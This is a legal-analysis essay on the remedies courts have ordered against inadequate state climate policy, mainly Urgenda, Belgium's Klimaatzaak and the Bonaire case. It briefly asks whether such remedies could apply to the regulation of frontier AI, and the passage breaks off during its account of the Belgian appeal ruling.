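# Court-ordered remedies against inadequate state risk policy, and whether they could work for frontier AI

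## Rights, remedies and the limits on what courts may order

Since 2015, courts in several countries have ruled that their government's climate policy was too weak to satisfy the law. These suits are framework cases, which challenge a state's overall policy on a danger rather than single projects or permits. In *Study on national climate litigation*, written for the Council of Europe, Setzer and Higham (2026) count at least 120 such cases worldwide since 2015, more than half of them in Europe. Governments are the natural defendants because they write the emissions rules that everybody else has to follow. When the claimants win, deciding on a remedy is harder than in most lawsuits. A court can order a builder to repair a badly built wall, but it is much less clear what it can order a state to do about inadequate plans for the next three decades.

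### A breach and what follows from it

In a judgment against a state, the court first decides whether the state broke a legal duty (the breach), and then what to order or declare because of that breach (the remedy).

A finding of breach does not determine the remedy, as a Belgian case shows. The association Klimaatzaak ("climate case") sued the federal state and the regions over their climate policy. The Brussels Court of First Instance found that the authorities had broken their duty of care by failing to provide good climate governance. It declined to set the emission targets that the claimants wanted because it thought this was a job for the legislature or the administration. The Court of Appeal also found the authorities at fault, but it overturned the refusal to set targets and ordered them to meet a stricter target for 2030, as Wewerinke-Singh and Mead (2025) recount in *Separation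 of Powers*.

The remedy that plaintiffs request can also determine whether a court considers the breach at all. In 2015, 21 young people sued the United States government in *Juliana v. United States*, claiming a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. The trial judge, Ann Aiken, split the case into a liability stage and a later remedies stage, so that she could consider possible orders once she knew what the government had done wrong. In 2020, before the case reached the remedies stage, a federal appeals court dismissed it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries and that there was a genuine dispute about whether federal policy was a substantial cause. But the plaintiffs had asked for a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and the majority held that no federal court had the power to order, design or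 supervise one. Under American law a court may hear a claim only if its ruling could redress the injury, so the breadth of the request led to the dismissal. Dernbach and Parenteau (2023), in *Judicial Remedies for Climate Disruption*, conclude more generally that whether a climate case survives such early objections depends largely on the remedy the plaintiffs seek.

### The duty to protect

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states of the Council of Europe, prohibits abuses such as torture and also imposes duties to act, which lawyers call positive obligations. Under Article 2, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects the right to respect for private and family life, a state can break the Convention if it knows of a serious danger, including one that private companies create, and fails to make adequate rules against it or to apply them.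 The state must take suitable measures, which it has considerable freedom to choose, but it does not have to guarantee that nobody comes to harm. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights applied this reasoning to climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. Setzer and Higham read the judgment as obliging states to regulate, both to cut emissions and to prepare for the warming that will still occur.

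Courts outside Europe have found similar duties in their own constitutions. The Lahore High Court held in *Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan* that the state's "delay and lethargy" in carrying out its own climate policy violated citizens' fundamental rights. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled similarly on the state's failure to stop deforestation in the Amazon.

The question arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because positive obligations are not limited to climate. A claimant could argue that a state has failed to protect life if it knows of grave dangers from such models and has few rules for the companies that build them. What follows assumes for the sake of argument that a court has agreed, and examines only what that court could order next.

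Neither article specifies a number, which causes much of the trouble over remedies. "Adequate" protection could mean cutting emissions by 20 per cent or by 60. A judge who wants to do more than declare that the state did too little needs an outside benchmark, such as a treaty commitment or a scientific range. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead find that judges in climate cases have usually taken this benchmark from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science and whose conclusions governments endorse.

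### The objection from the separation of powers

Judges who hold back after finding a breach usually do so because of the separation of powers, the division of tasks among legislature, government and courts. Cutting emissions costs money, and somebody has to decide who pays, how fast the cuts come and what the country gives up for them. Voters can remove politicians who decide this badly but cannot remove judges, so on this view elected politicians should set the target. Norway's Supreme Court reasoned this way when it upheld ten oil exploration licences in the Barents Sea, saying that decisions on basic environmental issues often call for a political balancing of interests, which elected bodies should do. New Zealand's High Court, in a suit against some of the country's largest emitters, added that if judges and Parliament came to different conclusions, the country could end up with two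 inconsistent net zero targets, and companies would not know which to follow.

Judges who reject the objection mostly accept that parliament and government choose the policy. They reply that the choice must stay within legal limits, and that determining those limits is ordinary work for a court. The Superior Court of Ontario held in *Mathur* that judges must review legislation against Canada's Charter of rights even when the subject is complex and contentious. The Dutch Supreme Court took the same position in *Urgenda*, adding that a court may order a result and leave the means to the state.

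This reply is strongest when the limit is clear, for instance when parliament has written a target into a statute and the government is missing it. It is weaker when the limit is a phrase like "the right to life", because the judge then has to decide much of what the phrase means, and the objection applies again. As Wewerinke-Singh and Mead acknowledge, the objection is stronger when courts rely on international norms, since a parliament has less control over the making of treaties than over its own statutes.

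How a country's constitution divides power predicts less than one might expect about what its courts will order. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead place legal systems on a scale from those where each branch keeps to its own function to those where the branches share functions and check one another. They put France, the Netherlands and Sweden nearer the first end, and Germany and the United States nearer the second. Yet Dutch judges were the first to order a state to cut its emissions on grounds other than a national statute, while American judges dismissed the *Juliana* case.

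The objection also does not apply equally at every stage of a case. It can arise when a court asks whether the dispute is fit for judges, whether the state has a duty, whether the state broke it, and what the state must now do. It stopped the Brussels court of first instance only at the fourth question. The kind of order matters too. The Norwegian judges thought that courts need less restraint when they review how a government reached a decision than when they review the political balance it struck.

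Bookman, Doyle and colleagues argue in *Let the courts decide?*, written for the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, that climate litigation can strengthen accountability. They also warn that relying heavily on judges risks a political backlash, and that rulings governments ignore can leave people disillusioned with democracy. If they are right, a bold order that a government ignores may do more damage than a modest one that it obeys.

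### Five remedies and four questions

Courts have answered inadequate climate policy with five main remedies, which can be compared by what the state must do, which body must do it, where the standard comes from, and who checks compliance. The second and third matter most for the separation of powers, because judges routinely give orders to ministers but hardly ever to parliaments, and a standard from the state's own statute is much easier to defend than one from outside. The fourth affects whether the state carries out the order. Lozada Gomez and Çalı (2025) observe in *From Litigation to Implementation* that winning in court does not always lead to implementation.

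Suppose a government has a legal duty to protect a river town from floods, and a court has found its protection inadequate. The court could respond with the following remedies, listed from least to most intrusive.

A declaration is a binding statement that the government broke the law, but it doesn't order the government to do anything specific. The Environmental Law Institute (2023) notes that American courts can grant one even when they refuse an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), and that the winners may later return to court to enforce it.

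Quashing means that the court annuls the flood plan and the ministry has to write a new one lawfully. But the town may have no valid plan in the meantime.

If the fault lies in the flood statute itself, a German court would probably issue a declaration of incompatibility. This means that the statute breaches the constitution but may stay in force until a deadline by which parliament must fix it. The delay makes sense because annulling a weak protective law at once would leave people with less protection than before.

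With a result order, the court tells the government that the dikes must withstand a flood of a certain height by a certain date. The government chooses how, for example by building higher dikes, widening the river bed or moving houses.

Supervision comes last, when the court keeps the case open after judgment and asks for evidence of progress. It may also set a penalty that the government must pay if it misses the deadline.

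| Remedy | What must the state do? | Which body? | Where does the standard come from? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | End the breach, in a way it chooses | Whichever body has the power | The legal duty, as the court reads it | Usually the claimants, by suing again |
| Quashing | Make the plan again, lawfully | The minister or agency behind the plan | Usually a statute | The claimants, by challenging the new plan |
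| Declaration of incompatibility | Amend the statute by a deadline | Parliament | The constitution | The constitutional court, on a new complaint |
| Result order | Reach a stated outcome by a date | The government, often with parliament's help | A benchmark, or the state's own target | The claimants, from published figures |
| Supervision, with or without a penalty | Prove progress, make up shortfalls, perhaps pay | The government | The earlier order | The court itself |

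The ranking is rough because supervision always accompanies another order, which can be very mild. In *Leghari*, the Lahore judges set no new target but created a commission of ministry officials, campaign groups and technical experts to monitor the policy the government had already adopted. This combined close supervision with few demands on the policy's content, so it arguably interferes less with politics than an unsupervised numerical target does. The categories also overlap. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead class the German climate ruling, *Neubauer*, as mainly procedural because it sent the matter back to the legislature without specifying a reduction figure, but they concede that it also had a substantive element.

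An order to legislate, which commands parliament or government to enact a particular law, is not on this ladder because many courts hold that they may not give one. Lozada Gomez and Çalı instead sort climate remedies by purpose: carrying out existing policy, setting targets, creating oversight bodies, or giving affected people a say. Their scheme suits the study of what happens after judgment, but legal form matters more for what a judge may order, because judges have separate powers for each form of order.

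### Which court hears the case

The remedies claimants can get depend on which court hears the case, and many countries have several kinds of court. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global trends in climate change litigation*, the annual survey from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, note that some jurisdictions have separate apex courts, meaning courts of last resort, for constitutional, civil and administrative law.

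A constitutional court tests statutes against the constitution. It typically remedies a violation by striking the statute down or giving the legislature a deadline, and Germany's court has strong powers to do this. Administrative courts review what the government does under the statutes, such as adopting a plan, issuing a decree or refusing to act. Their classic remedy is annulment, though some can also issue orders. France's Council of State, for example, told the government to take "all necessary measures" by March 2022 to meet a target already in French law. Civil courts deal with wrongs between parties, and the state can be sued there like any other defendant for breaching a duty of care. These courts can therefore use ordinary civil remedies, including injunctions and, in the Netherlands and Belgium, penalty payments.

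A German who wins before the constitutional court can expect it to set parliament a deadline, while a Dutch claimant with much the same grievance can get a numerical target from a civil judge. Dutch judges may not review statutes against the national constitution, but they must apply Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights directly, and the climate claimants won on that basis. In common-law countries such as Ireland and the United States, the same judges hear many kinds of claim, so the remedy depends on the legal ground. Even a good ground does not guarantee an injunction. Dernbach and Parenteau stress that an American judge who finds a violation of a statute must still weigh the harm to each side and the public interest before granting one.

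### How often claimants win

The main volume of the Grantham survey provides the most useful base rate. Setzer and Higham identify 215 cases against governments in which an apex court has given a decision since 2015, and more than half of the decisions favoured climate action. Framework cases succeeded less often. At least 49 reached an apex court, and 18 of these had outcomes that favoured climate action, a success rate of about 37 per cent.

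On that figure, claimants who attack a whole policy lose more often than they win in the highest courts. It supports little more than that, because it includes procedural rulings and refusals to hear a case, so a loss need not mean that judges examined the policy and found it good enough. In their Council of Europe study, Setzer and Higham report that Europe's apex courts rejected many of the failed climate cases on admissibility or similar grounds without considering the merits. If, purely for illustration, 15 of the 31 losses were of that sort, claimants would have won 18 of the remaining 34 cases. Procedural wins can also count as successes, so excluding them might lower the success rate.

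The category is also loosely defined. The successes that Setzer and Higham cite include *Finch v. Surrey County Council*, which concerned the permit for one oil site, and *Leghari*, which came from a High Court. Removing both would leave 16 wins in 47 cases, or 34 per cent, so the treatment of dismissals affects the win rate more. Results also vary by country. In apex-court cases against governments generally, claimants do very well in South and Southeast Asia, where constitutions contain environmental rights, and poorly in Germany and North America. An average across such different systems is of little use for predicting the next judgment in any one of them.

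Setzer and Higham acknowledge the limits of scoring judgments. They list *Sacchi v. Argentina*, which the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child dismissed, as unfavourable, although it arguably helped claimants by clarifying several points of international law. The score also omits what matters most for a study of remedies, which is what the court ordered and what the government did afterwards. A bare declaration and an order to cut national emissions by a quarter each count as one of the 18.

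## An order to reach a number by a date: Urgenda

The Dutch Urgenda case is the leading example of a result order, which sets an outcome and a date and leaves the means to the state. The courts ordered the State to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) gave the final ruling and explained at length how judges can derive a percentage from a right as general as the right to life.

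In November 2012 the foundation Urgenda asked the Dutch prime minister to cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2020 (Mayer 2023, *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*). The government refused. Urgenda then sued under a provision of the Civil Code that lets interest groups claim on behalf of others, asking for a cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25. The Hague District Court ordered 25 per cent in June 2015. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in October 2018, and the Supreme Court rejected the State's last appeal on 20 December 2019, about a year before the deadline.

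The legal basis for the order changed on appeal. The District Court held that Urgenda could not rely on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention, because a foundation is not a victim of a violation. It found instead that the State had breached its duty of care under Dutch tort law. The Court of Appeal let Urgenda invoke the two articles on behalf of the residents it represented. The Supreme Court agreed, because the victim requirement governs who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights, not who may sue in Dutch courts. The 25 per cent figure stayed the same, which suggests that it depended more on the benchmark than on which of the two duties the courts applied.

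### From a range to a number

The State did not contest that climate change posed a real threat to people in the Netherlands, and it accepted the need for steep cuts in emissions, with a target of 95 per cent by 2050. The parties disagreed about pace. The State wanted to make only the Dutch contribution to a 20 per cent cut across the European Union by 2020, and to cut faster afterwards.

The duty to protect arises only if the risk is "real and immediate". The Supreme Court read "immediate" to mean that the risk threatens people directly, even if the harm lies decades away. Since every country contributes to warming, the Court held that each must do "its part". It relied on the United Nations climate convention, which makes every member responsible for acting, and on the general rule that a state must answer for its own contribution to a shared harm, as when several states pollute one river.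 It reasoned that if a small share of global emissions were an excuse, countries could easily avoid responsibility by pointing at one another.

The Court accepted that the size of the Dutch share is in principle a question for politicians. A judge may only ask whether the State has dropped below the clear lower limit of its fair share. Doing nothing would fall below that limit, but a judge needs objective grounds to set it above zero. The Court thought a very broad international consensus based on science could provide them, even if no treaty made the figure binding. It took this approach from the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention in the light of "common ground" among states, including texts that the state in question has not ratified. The Court also read Article 13 of the Convention, the right to an effective remedy, as obliging judges to look for a concrete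 standard before deciding that they cannot rule. But it told them to find a duty to meet such a standard only in clear-cut cases. The Hague Court of Appeal later saw no comparable consensus for a single company, and in 2024 it set aside an order that Shell cut its emissions by a fixed percentage.

The range came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report contained a scenario for holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million, a level that offers a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 2°C. In that scenario, developed countries' emissions are 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels in 2020 and 80 to 95 per cent below them by mid-century. The scenario did not bind governments, so the judges looked at how governments had used it. The Bali conference of 2007 referred to it. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries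 to raise their pledges to the range, and at Durban a year later they called for "at least" 25 to 40 per cent. The Doha, Warsaw, Lima and Paris conferences repeated the call, and European Union institutions said a 30 per cent cut was needed. The Court concluded that this amounted to common ground.

The State objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges replied that the climate convention makes each state individually responsible. States may agree to divide a joint target, they said, but the Netherlands had not claimed any such agreement here. The State also had not explained why it should do less than the average. Dutch emissions per head were high, and the country already had to make one of the larger percentage cuts in the European Union, which suggested that it had the means to do so.

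The State's remaining argument was that it could catch up later. Each tonne emitted uses up part of a limited carbon budget, so delay means steeper and more expensive cuts afterwards and a greater risk of passing a tipping point. The State accepted this, so it had to show how a smaller cut by 2020 could still lead to a safe outcome, but it told the judges only that there "are certainly possibilities". By the time of the appeal, forecasters expected a cut of 23 per cent in 2020, with a margin from 19 to 27, and the Court of Appeal held that this was too much uncertainty given how serious the danger was.

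All three courts settled on 25 per cent, the bottom of the range. The District Court held that anything less breached the State's duty of care, but that the choice between 25 and 40 per cent fell within the State's discretion, so a judge could not order more. The Supreme Court likewise called 25 per cent an absolute minimum. The figure was cautious, since Dutch policy had once aimed at 30 per cent and the European Union as a whole was on course for 26 to 27. When the appeal judges asked the State what a straight-line path to its own 2030 target implied for 2020, the State answered 28 per cent.

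The Court upheld an order to achieve a result, even though the Convention does not oblige a state to guarantee one. The two are consistent if "result" means something different in each case. The Convention does not guarantee safety from climate change, which no single state could promise. The order required a national cut in emissions, which is a result for a minister choosing policies but only a measure for the person whom the Convention protects.

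### What the State had already accepted

Until 2011 the Netherlands aimed to cut its emissions by 30 per cent by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries' pledges fell short of the 25 to 40 per cent "necessary to stay on a credible track" towards the 2°C limit. Two years later the government adopted the lower European target. The Court of Appeal noted that the government never gave a scientific reason for the change, although the evidence of danger had grown.

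This history undercut the State's argument that the range was meant only for the group, because the State had derived a national target from it. It made the lack of an explanation more damaging, since the judges were asking why a policy the minister had described as not credible had become responsible. It also weakened the State's claim that 25 per cent was too heavy a burden, because the State had planned to do more.

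The judges did not treat the old target of 30 per cent as a promise, since they did not order the State to meet it. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, a government may change its target, but it may have to justify a retreat from a widely accepted minimum. Urgenda would probably have had a case even if the Netherlands had never adopted the range, because the conference decisions would still have existed. But the argument for applying the group's range to the Netherlands alone would then have rested mostly on Dutch wealth and emissions per head, and the State could have argued more convincingly that it had always understood the figure differently.

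### Why this was not an order to legislate

The State also argued that, whether or not the number was justified, the order was unlawful because Dutch courts may not order anyone to legislate. The Supreme Court started from the general rule in Article 3:296 of the Civil Code that a court can order anyone, including the government, to fulfil a legal obligation. The article allows exceptions based on statute or on the nature of the obligation. The ban on orders to legislate is an exception of the second kind, so the Court asked what the reasons for it were and how far they reached.

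One reason is that judges should not interfere in the political process of lawmaking. The Court observed that this does not require them to stay out of politics altogether. Dutch judges must already refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty provision, and they may declare that a public body acts unlawfully by failing to legislate. But only the legislature may decide whether a law with a particular content is desirable.

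The other reason is that a civil judgment binds only the parties, while a statute binds everyone. If a judge ordered parliament to ban coal-fired power, the owners of the power stations would have to obey rules that a judge had in effect written, in a case where they had no chance to speak. An order to achieve a goal does not have this effect, because the legislature still decides what any new statute says.

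From these reasons the Court drew a narrow rule that judges may not order legislation with specific content. They may declare that the absence of a law is unlawful, and they may order a public body to take measures towards a goal, as the 25 per cent order did. The State pointed out that many of the possible measures would need new statutes, but the Court thought this made no difference as long as the State chose which measures to take. The Court of Appeal had also given a weaker answer, that the State had not shown legislation to be the only way to comply. The Supreme Court's reasoning does not depend on that, so it would also cover a case in which some new law is unavoidable.

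The distinction between ordering a result and ordering the means matters because a state can cut emissions by 25 per cent by closing power stations, taxing fuel or shrinking livestock herds, and these burden very different people. But how much freedom the order leaves depends on the time available. In 2015 the State had more than five years and a wide choice of measures. After the final judgment it had one year, and only quick measures could help. When the State complained about the short time, the judges answered that the order had been in force since 2015 and that the State could have started then.

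### Objections and replies

Academic critics have questioned how the number was derived. They can argue that an IPCC scenario describes one way of meeting a temperature goal and does not establish what any country owes, and that the range covered a group of countries as a whole. They can add that the next IPCC report, of 2013 and 2014, contained no figures for 2020 and described many other pathways. If all this is true, 25 per cent is one of several defensible choices for the Netherlands, not a legal minimum.

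The Supreme Court could accept the first premise because it took the obligation from the Convention and used the science and the conference decisions only to measure it. It answered the point about the newer report by noting that the report looked at later years and that conferences in 2014 and 2015 still cited the old range. According to the judgment, 87 per cent of the new scenarios that reach the 450 level also assumed that people would one day remove huge quantities of carbon dioxide from the air. No technology could do that on the necessary scale, and the judges thought it irresponsible to count on one.

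The premise about the group is the hardest to justify. Two countries that each emitted 100 units in 1990 achieve a joint cut of 25 per cent if one cuts 15 and the other 35, so a group target alone doesn't determine how much each should cut. The judges dealt with this partly by placing the burden of proof on the State to show why it should cut less. Most ways of sharing the effort would have required a rich country with high emissions per head to cut by at least the average. The same reasoning would have been much less convincing for a poorer member of the group.

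Another objection accepts the science but appeals to the separation of powers. The State had chosen to cut emissions slowly at first and faster later, and the judges replaced that choice with their own by ordering a 25 per cent cut by 2020. The usual reply is that courts may enforce legal limits on policy, but how persuasive this is here depends on how clear the limit was. The danger was undisputed, governments had repeated the figure for years, and the State gave almost no reasons for departing from it. If any of these had been missing, the order would look much more like a policy decision.

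Mayer adds a practical version of this objection, that judges have neither the time nor the expertise to design a climate policy and that an emissions target is a poor substitute for one. He thinks a target with a short deadline, detached from existing policies, will tempt a government into measures that improve the national emissions figures but do little for the climate.

Dutch emissions are a small part of the world total, and the State's last objection was that cutting them might achieve nothing. It pointed partly to the European emissions trading system, which caps the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade permits under the cap. If the Netherlands closes a coal plant, a plant in another country can buy the unused permits and emit more (the "waterbed effect"). The State also feared that companies would move production to countries with weaker rules.

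The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Dutch share of emissions was too small to matter, reasoning that no reduction is negligible because each leaves more room in the carbon budget. The State also raised the waterbed effect, in which Dutch cuts free up permits for use elsewhere in Europe. The Court of Appeal answered that other European countries have their own responsibilities and can't be assumed to do less, and that Germany, Britain, Denmark, Sweden and France were ahead of the Netherlands. This answer is rather weak, because freed permits can be sold to emitters in other countries whatever their governments intend. A better reply is that the order covered all national emissions, while the trading system covers only about half of Europe's, so the State could have looked for cuts outside it. The Court of Appeal also found that the State had offered no evidence that companies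 would move abroad.

### How the Netherlands reached 25 per cent

The government met the target, narrowly. Estimates of the 2020 cut rose steadily, as the official figures that Mayer collects make clear.

| Date of estimate | Cut in 2020 against 1990 | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 17% | Forecast before the District Court, including some planned measures |
| December 2015 | 18% | Forecast |
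| 2017 and 2019 | 23% | Forecast |
| March 2021 | 24.5% | Preliminary result |
| September 2021 | 25.4% | Refined preliminary result |
| April 2022 | 25.5% | Official inventory |

In the official inventory, emissions fell from 220.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 to 164.3 million in 2020. The measurement error is large compared with the margin by which this cut exceeded the required 25 per cent. Mayer calculates a 69 per cent probability that the true cut was at least 25 per cent.

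Much of the rise in the forecasts before 2020 came from new assumptions about things like fuel prices and from changes in how statisticians count emissions. The Dutch inventory published in 2014 put 1990 emissions at 211.8 million tonnes. A 25 per cent cut from that base allows 158.9 million tonnes, while the same cut from the later, revised base allows 165.4 million. The difference of 6.5 million tonnes overstates how much the revisions helped the State, because they also changed the figures for later years. In 2019 the Supreme Court noted that the new method made the percentage easier to reach although the situation was actually more serious.

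None of the three judgments specified how to count emissions. The order applied to emissions "at the end of 2020", which, taken literally, would mean comparing a few winter weeks with the whole of 1990. The government sensibly counted the whole year, used the inventory it must submit to the United Nations, and left out emissions from forestry and land use. It also assumed that emissions had to stay at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels in later years, though Mayer finds the legal basis for this unclear.

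Statistics Netherlands reported in March 2021 that emissions had fallen by 8 per cent in 2020, to what it then estimated was 24.5 per cent below the 1990 level. This implies that emissions in 2019 were only about 18 per cent below that level. Temporary pandemic lockdowns explain part of the drop. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* classes the judgment as implemented, but adds that in the following years Dutch emissions were no longer 25 per cent below 1990, partly because they rebounded after the lockdowns. This shortfall breached the order if the order set a lasting floor, as the government assumed, but not if it applied only to 2020.

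The State adopted measures because of the case. In March 2019 the minister for climate policy sent parliament a list of measures and linked them to the 2018 appeal ruling. The government ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by 23 December 2019 instead of in 2024, and it ended a tax exemption for imported waste. In March 2020 it doubled that year's subsidy budget for green energy from €2 billion to €4 billion, explicitly to help reach the target. Parliament had banned coal power without carbon capture in December 2019, and in July 2021 it limited coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions in 2022 to 2024 to 35 per cent of earlier levels. That limit came too late to affect 2020 emissions, but it makes sense if the government believed the target still applied. Other measures covered methane, nitrous oxide, biofuels for shipping and the electricity grid.

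### What the ruling itself contributed

A government can obey an order without the order having made much difference. Mayer tried to measure the effect of Urgenda by estimating what Dutch emissions would have been without the case. He combined existing studies with his own calculations, and he acknowledges deep uncertainties in the result.

Mayer finds that the measures adopted because of the rulings cut Dutch emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 level. That is about 2 per cent of the total fall since 1990, which was about 56 million tonnes. He concludes that the country met the target mainly through circumstances outside the government's control. His figures also allow a slightly more favourable reading. Without the measures, the official cut would have been 24.9 per cent instead of 25.5, so they may have enabled the State to meet the 25 per cent target.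 But the difference is much smaller than the error in the inventory, so nobody can be sure whether the country would have missed the target without them.

Mayer estimates that the worldwide effect was worse, with a net increase in emissions of 0.3 million tonnes from 2020 to 2029. Most of the measures cut Dutch emissions by moving them abroad, and one raised global emissions. After the Netherlands taxed the disposal of foreign waste, some British waste that Dutch plants would have burned went into British landfills instead, which produced more emissions overall.

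This increase over ten years is less than 0.2 per cent of Dutch emissions in 2020 alone. Given the uncertainties, it is safer to read it as an effect close to zero than as proof that the ruling did harm. The finding still matters for the choice of remedy because it shows the weakness the State had warned about. If an order counts only national emissions, a country can comply by moving emissions abroad instead of preventing them.

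Mayer's wider claim, that the case if anything impeded climate action, has less support. He suggests that the litigation may have interfered with international negotiations and that ineffective measures may have eroded political support for better ones. International IDEA, by contrast, reports that the judgment added pressure to finish the Climate Act of 2019, which set a 49 per cent target for 2030, although the government was already preparing the act. Both effects are hard to measure.

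The disappointment seems due partly to the State's delay and partly to the form of the order. The State had to comply from June 2015, even while it appealed, and it sent its main list of measures to parliament almost four years later. Had it started at once, it could have chosen better policies that take longer to work. But judges can expect a reluctant government to wait, and the order contained no intermediate targets, duty to report back or penalty to discourage delay. The Brussels Court of Appeal, by contrast, kept the *Klimaatzaak* case open after ordering an emissions target.

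### Bonaire: targets in law, but no figures

Six years after the Supreme Court's judgment, the same district court had to decide what the State owed the roughly 26,000 inhabitants of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Greenpeace Netherlands and eight islanders had sued. In September 2024 the court let Greenpeace's case proceed but declared the islanders' own claims inadmissible because Greenpeace already represented their interests, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace Netherlands and 8 citizens of Bonaire v the Netherlands*.

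On 28 January 2026, the Hague District Court found that the State had violated the right to private and family life and had discriminated against the islanders (*Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*). Officials had known for three decades that Bonaire was especially vulnerable to climate change, but they began work on a coherent plan only after a recommendation in 2023. National policy on emissions also fell short of standards that countries had agreed within the United Nations. The Climate Act set only a non-binding aim of cutting emissions to 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030, and the chance of achieving it was less than 5 per cent. The State had no concrete plans for 2030 to 2050.

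The court gave the State eighteen months to write binding economy-wide emissions targets into national law, with interim targets on the way to net zero in 2050. The State must also disclose how much it may still emit, and draw up an adaptation plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030. But Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) points out that the judges prescribed no figures.

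The Bonaire order goes further than *Urgenda* on legislation. The 2015 *Urgenda* order would have allowed the State to comply without passing a statute, if it could find a way. The Bonaire order requires a change in the law and specifies that the targets must be binding, cover the whole economy and include intermediate steps. It demands less on substance, because the State picks the percentages, although they must fit the Paris Agreement.

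Whether such an order is lawful depends on what the Supreme Court meant by legislation with "a particular, specific content". The State could argue that a binding, economy-wide target is specific enough, and that the 2019 judgment protects the legislature's freedom to decide whether to pass such a law. Greenpeace could reply that the numbers are the real content of a climate law and that the judges left them open. The concern for outsiders also seems weaker here than in the coal example, since a national target binds the government and imposes nothing directly on companies or citizens. The State's argument is closer to the wording of the 2019 judgment, which permits orders to pursue a goal but does not mention orders to write the goal into a statute.

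The State appealed in April 2026. The climate minister, Stientje van Veldhoven, cited "weighty legal reasons", including that aviation and shipping fall under international rules (Welingelichte Kringen, *Staat gaat in hoger beroep tegen uitspraak klimaatzaak Bonaire*). The order still applied during the appeal, and the government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the part about economy-wide targets. In July, the Dutch broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking measures to meet its obligations towards Bonaire (Quell, 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*).

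On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal refused most of the State's request to pause the order. It allowed the State to leave out international aviation and shipping, because Greenpeace had never asked for targets on them and the district court should not have awarded more than was claimed (Nieuws.nl, *Hof*, 2026). At the hearing the State's lawyer had argued that the European target of 55 per cent only obliges a single member state to make an effort. The rest of the order remains in force, and the State must have its targets in law by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026).

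The refusal decided only what the State must do during the appeal. That appeal was still pending on 4 December 2026, when the government wrote to parliament about the next steps (*Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026, on 1848.nl). Unless the judges rule before the end of July 2027, the State will have to legislate under an order it is still appealing.

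## Court supervision and money penalties: Klimaatzaak and the French cases

The *Urgenda* order did not require the Dutch State to report on its progress or to pay for delay. A court can add both requirements by supervising the state after judgment and attaching a penalty payment to its order. Unlike damages, which compensate for harm, the penalty is meant to make the state comply, and a state that complies in time pays nothing. Judges may set it per day, per month or as a single amount. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the claimant who won the order receives the money, while French administrative judges can send some or all of it elsewhere.

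The Belgian *Klimaatzaak* litigation illustrates most of these possibilities. The first court refused to set an emissions target, but the appeal court ordered one, kept the case open and postponed its decision on money penalties.

### The 2021 judgment: a breach but no order

In 2015 the association Klimaatzaak and a group of citizens sued the Belgian federal state and the three regions, Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital. The regions legislate on the environment, planning and renewable energy, and no single level of government is responsible for climate policy as a whole (Slautsky 2024, *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge*). Flanders first asked the judges to change the language of the case from French or split it into French and Dutch halves. The Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, settled that dispute only in April 2018, according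 to CRISP, a Belgian centre for political research. Almost 60,000 citizens eventually joined the claim. The judges rejected an application to join on behalf of 82 trees because trees have no legal personality in Belgium.

The claimants wanted emissions cuts of 42 to 48 per cent by 2025 and of at least 55 to 65 per cent by 2030. On 17 June 2021 the Brussels Court of First Instance found all four authorities in breach of their duty of care in tort and of Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention, but it refused to set targets. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court reasoned that no European or international rule required these particular cuts and that the scientific report behind them, whatever its merits, had no legal force. It considered the pace of Belgium's cuts, and how its governments shared them, "the result of a political decision with which the Court cannot interfere".

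Slautsky calls this victory primarily symbolic. The claimants had a judgment that four governments had broken the law, but they could not use it to make any of them take specific action.

Klimaatzaak appealed in November 2021, arguing that the judges had confused two kinds of fault. In Belgian tort law, a public authority is at fault if it breaks a specific rule or if it fails to act as a prudent authority would. No treaty required Belgium to cut emissions by 55 per cent, but a prudent government might still have cut that much, given what it knew about the danger. Klimaatzaak complained that the court, when it considered targets, had never decided how much a prudent government would have cut.

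### How the appeal court reached 55 per cent

The Brussels Court of Appeal ruled on 30 November 2023. It first assessed the years 2013 to 2020, using the same minimum as the Dutch judges, a 25 per cent cut in emissions by 2020. It added that the IPCC's 2018 report should have led the authorities to raise this to at least 30 per cent. The court presumed a breach if both the target and the results were inadequate, unless the authorities could show that doing more would have been a disproportionate burden. Verfassungsblog's *The Belgian Climate Case* (2023) points out that the judges also disregarded the fall in emissions during the pandemic, because policy had not caused it. The federal state, Flanders and Brussels failed this test.

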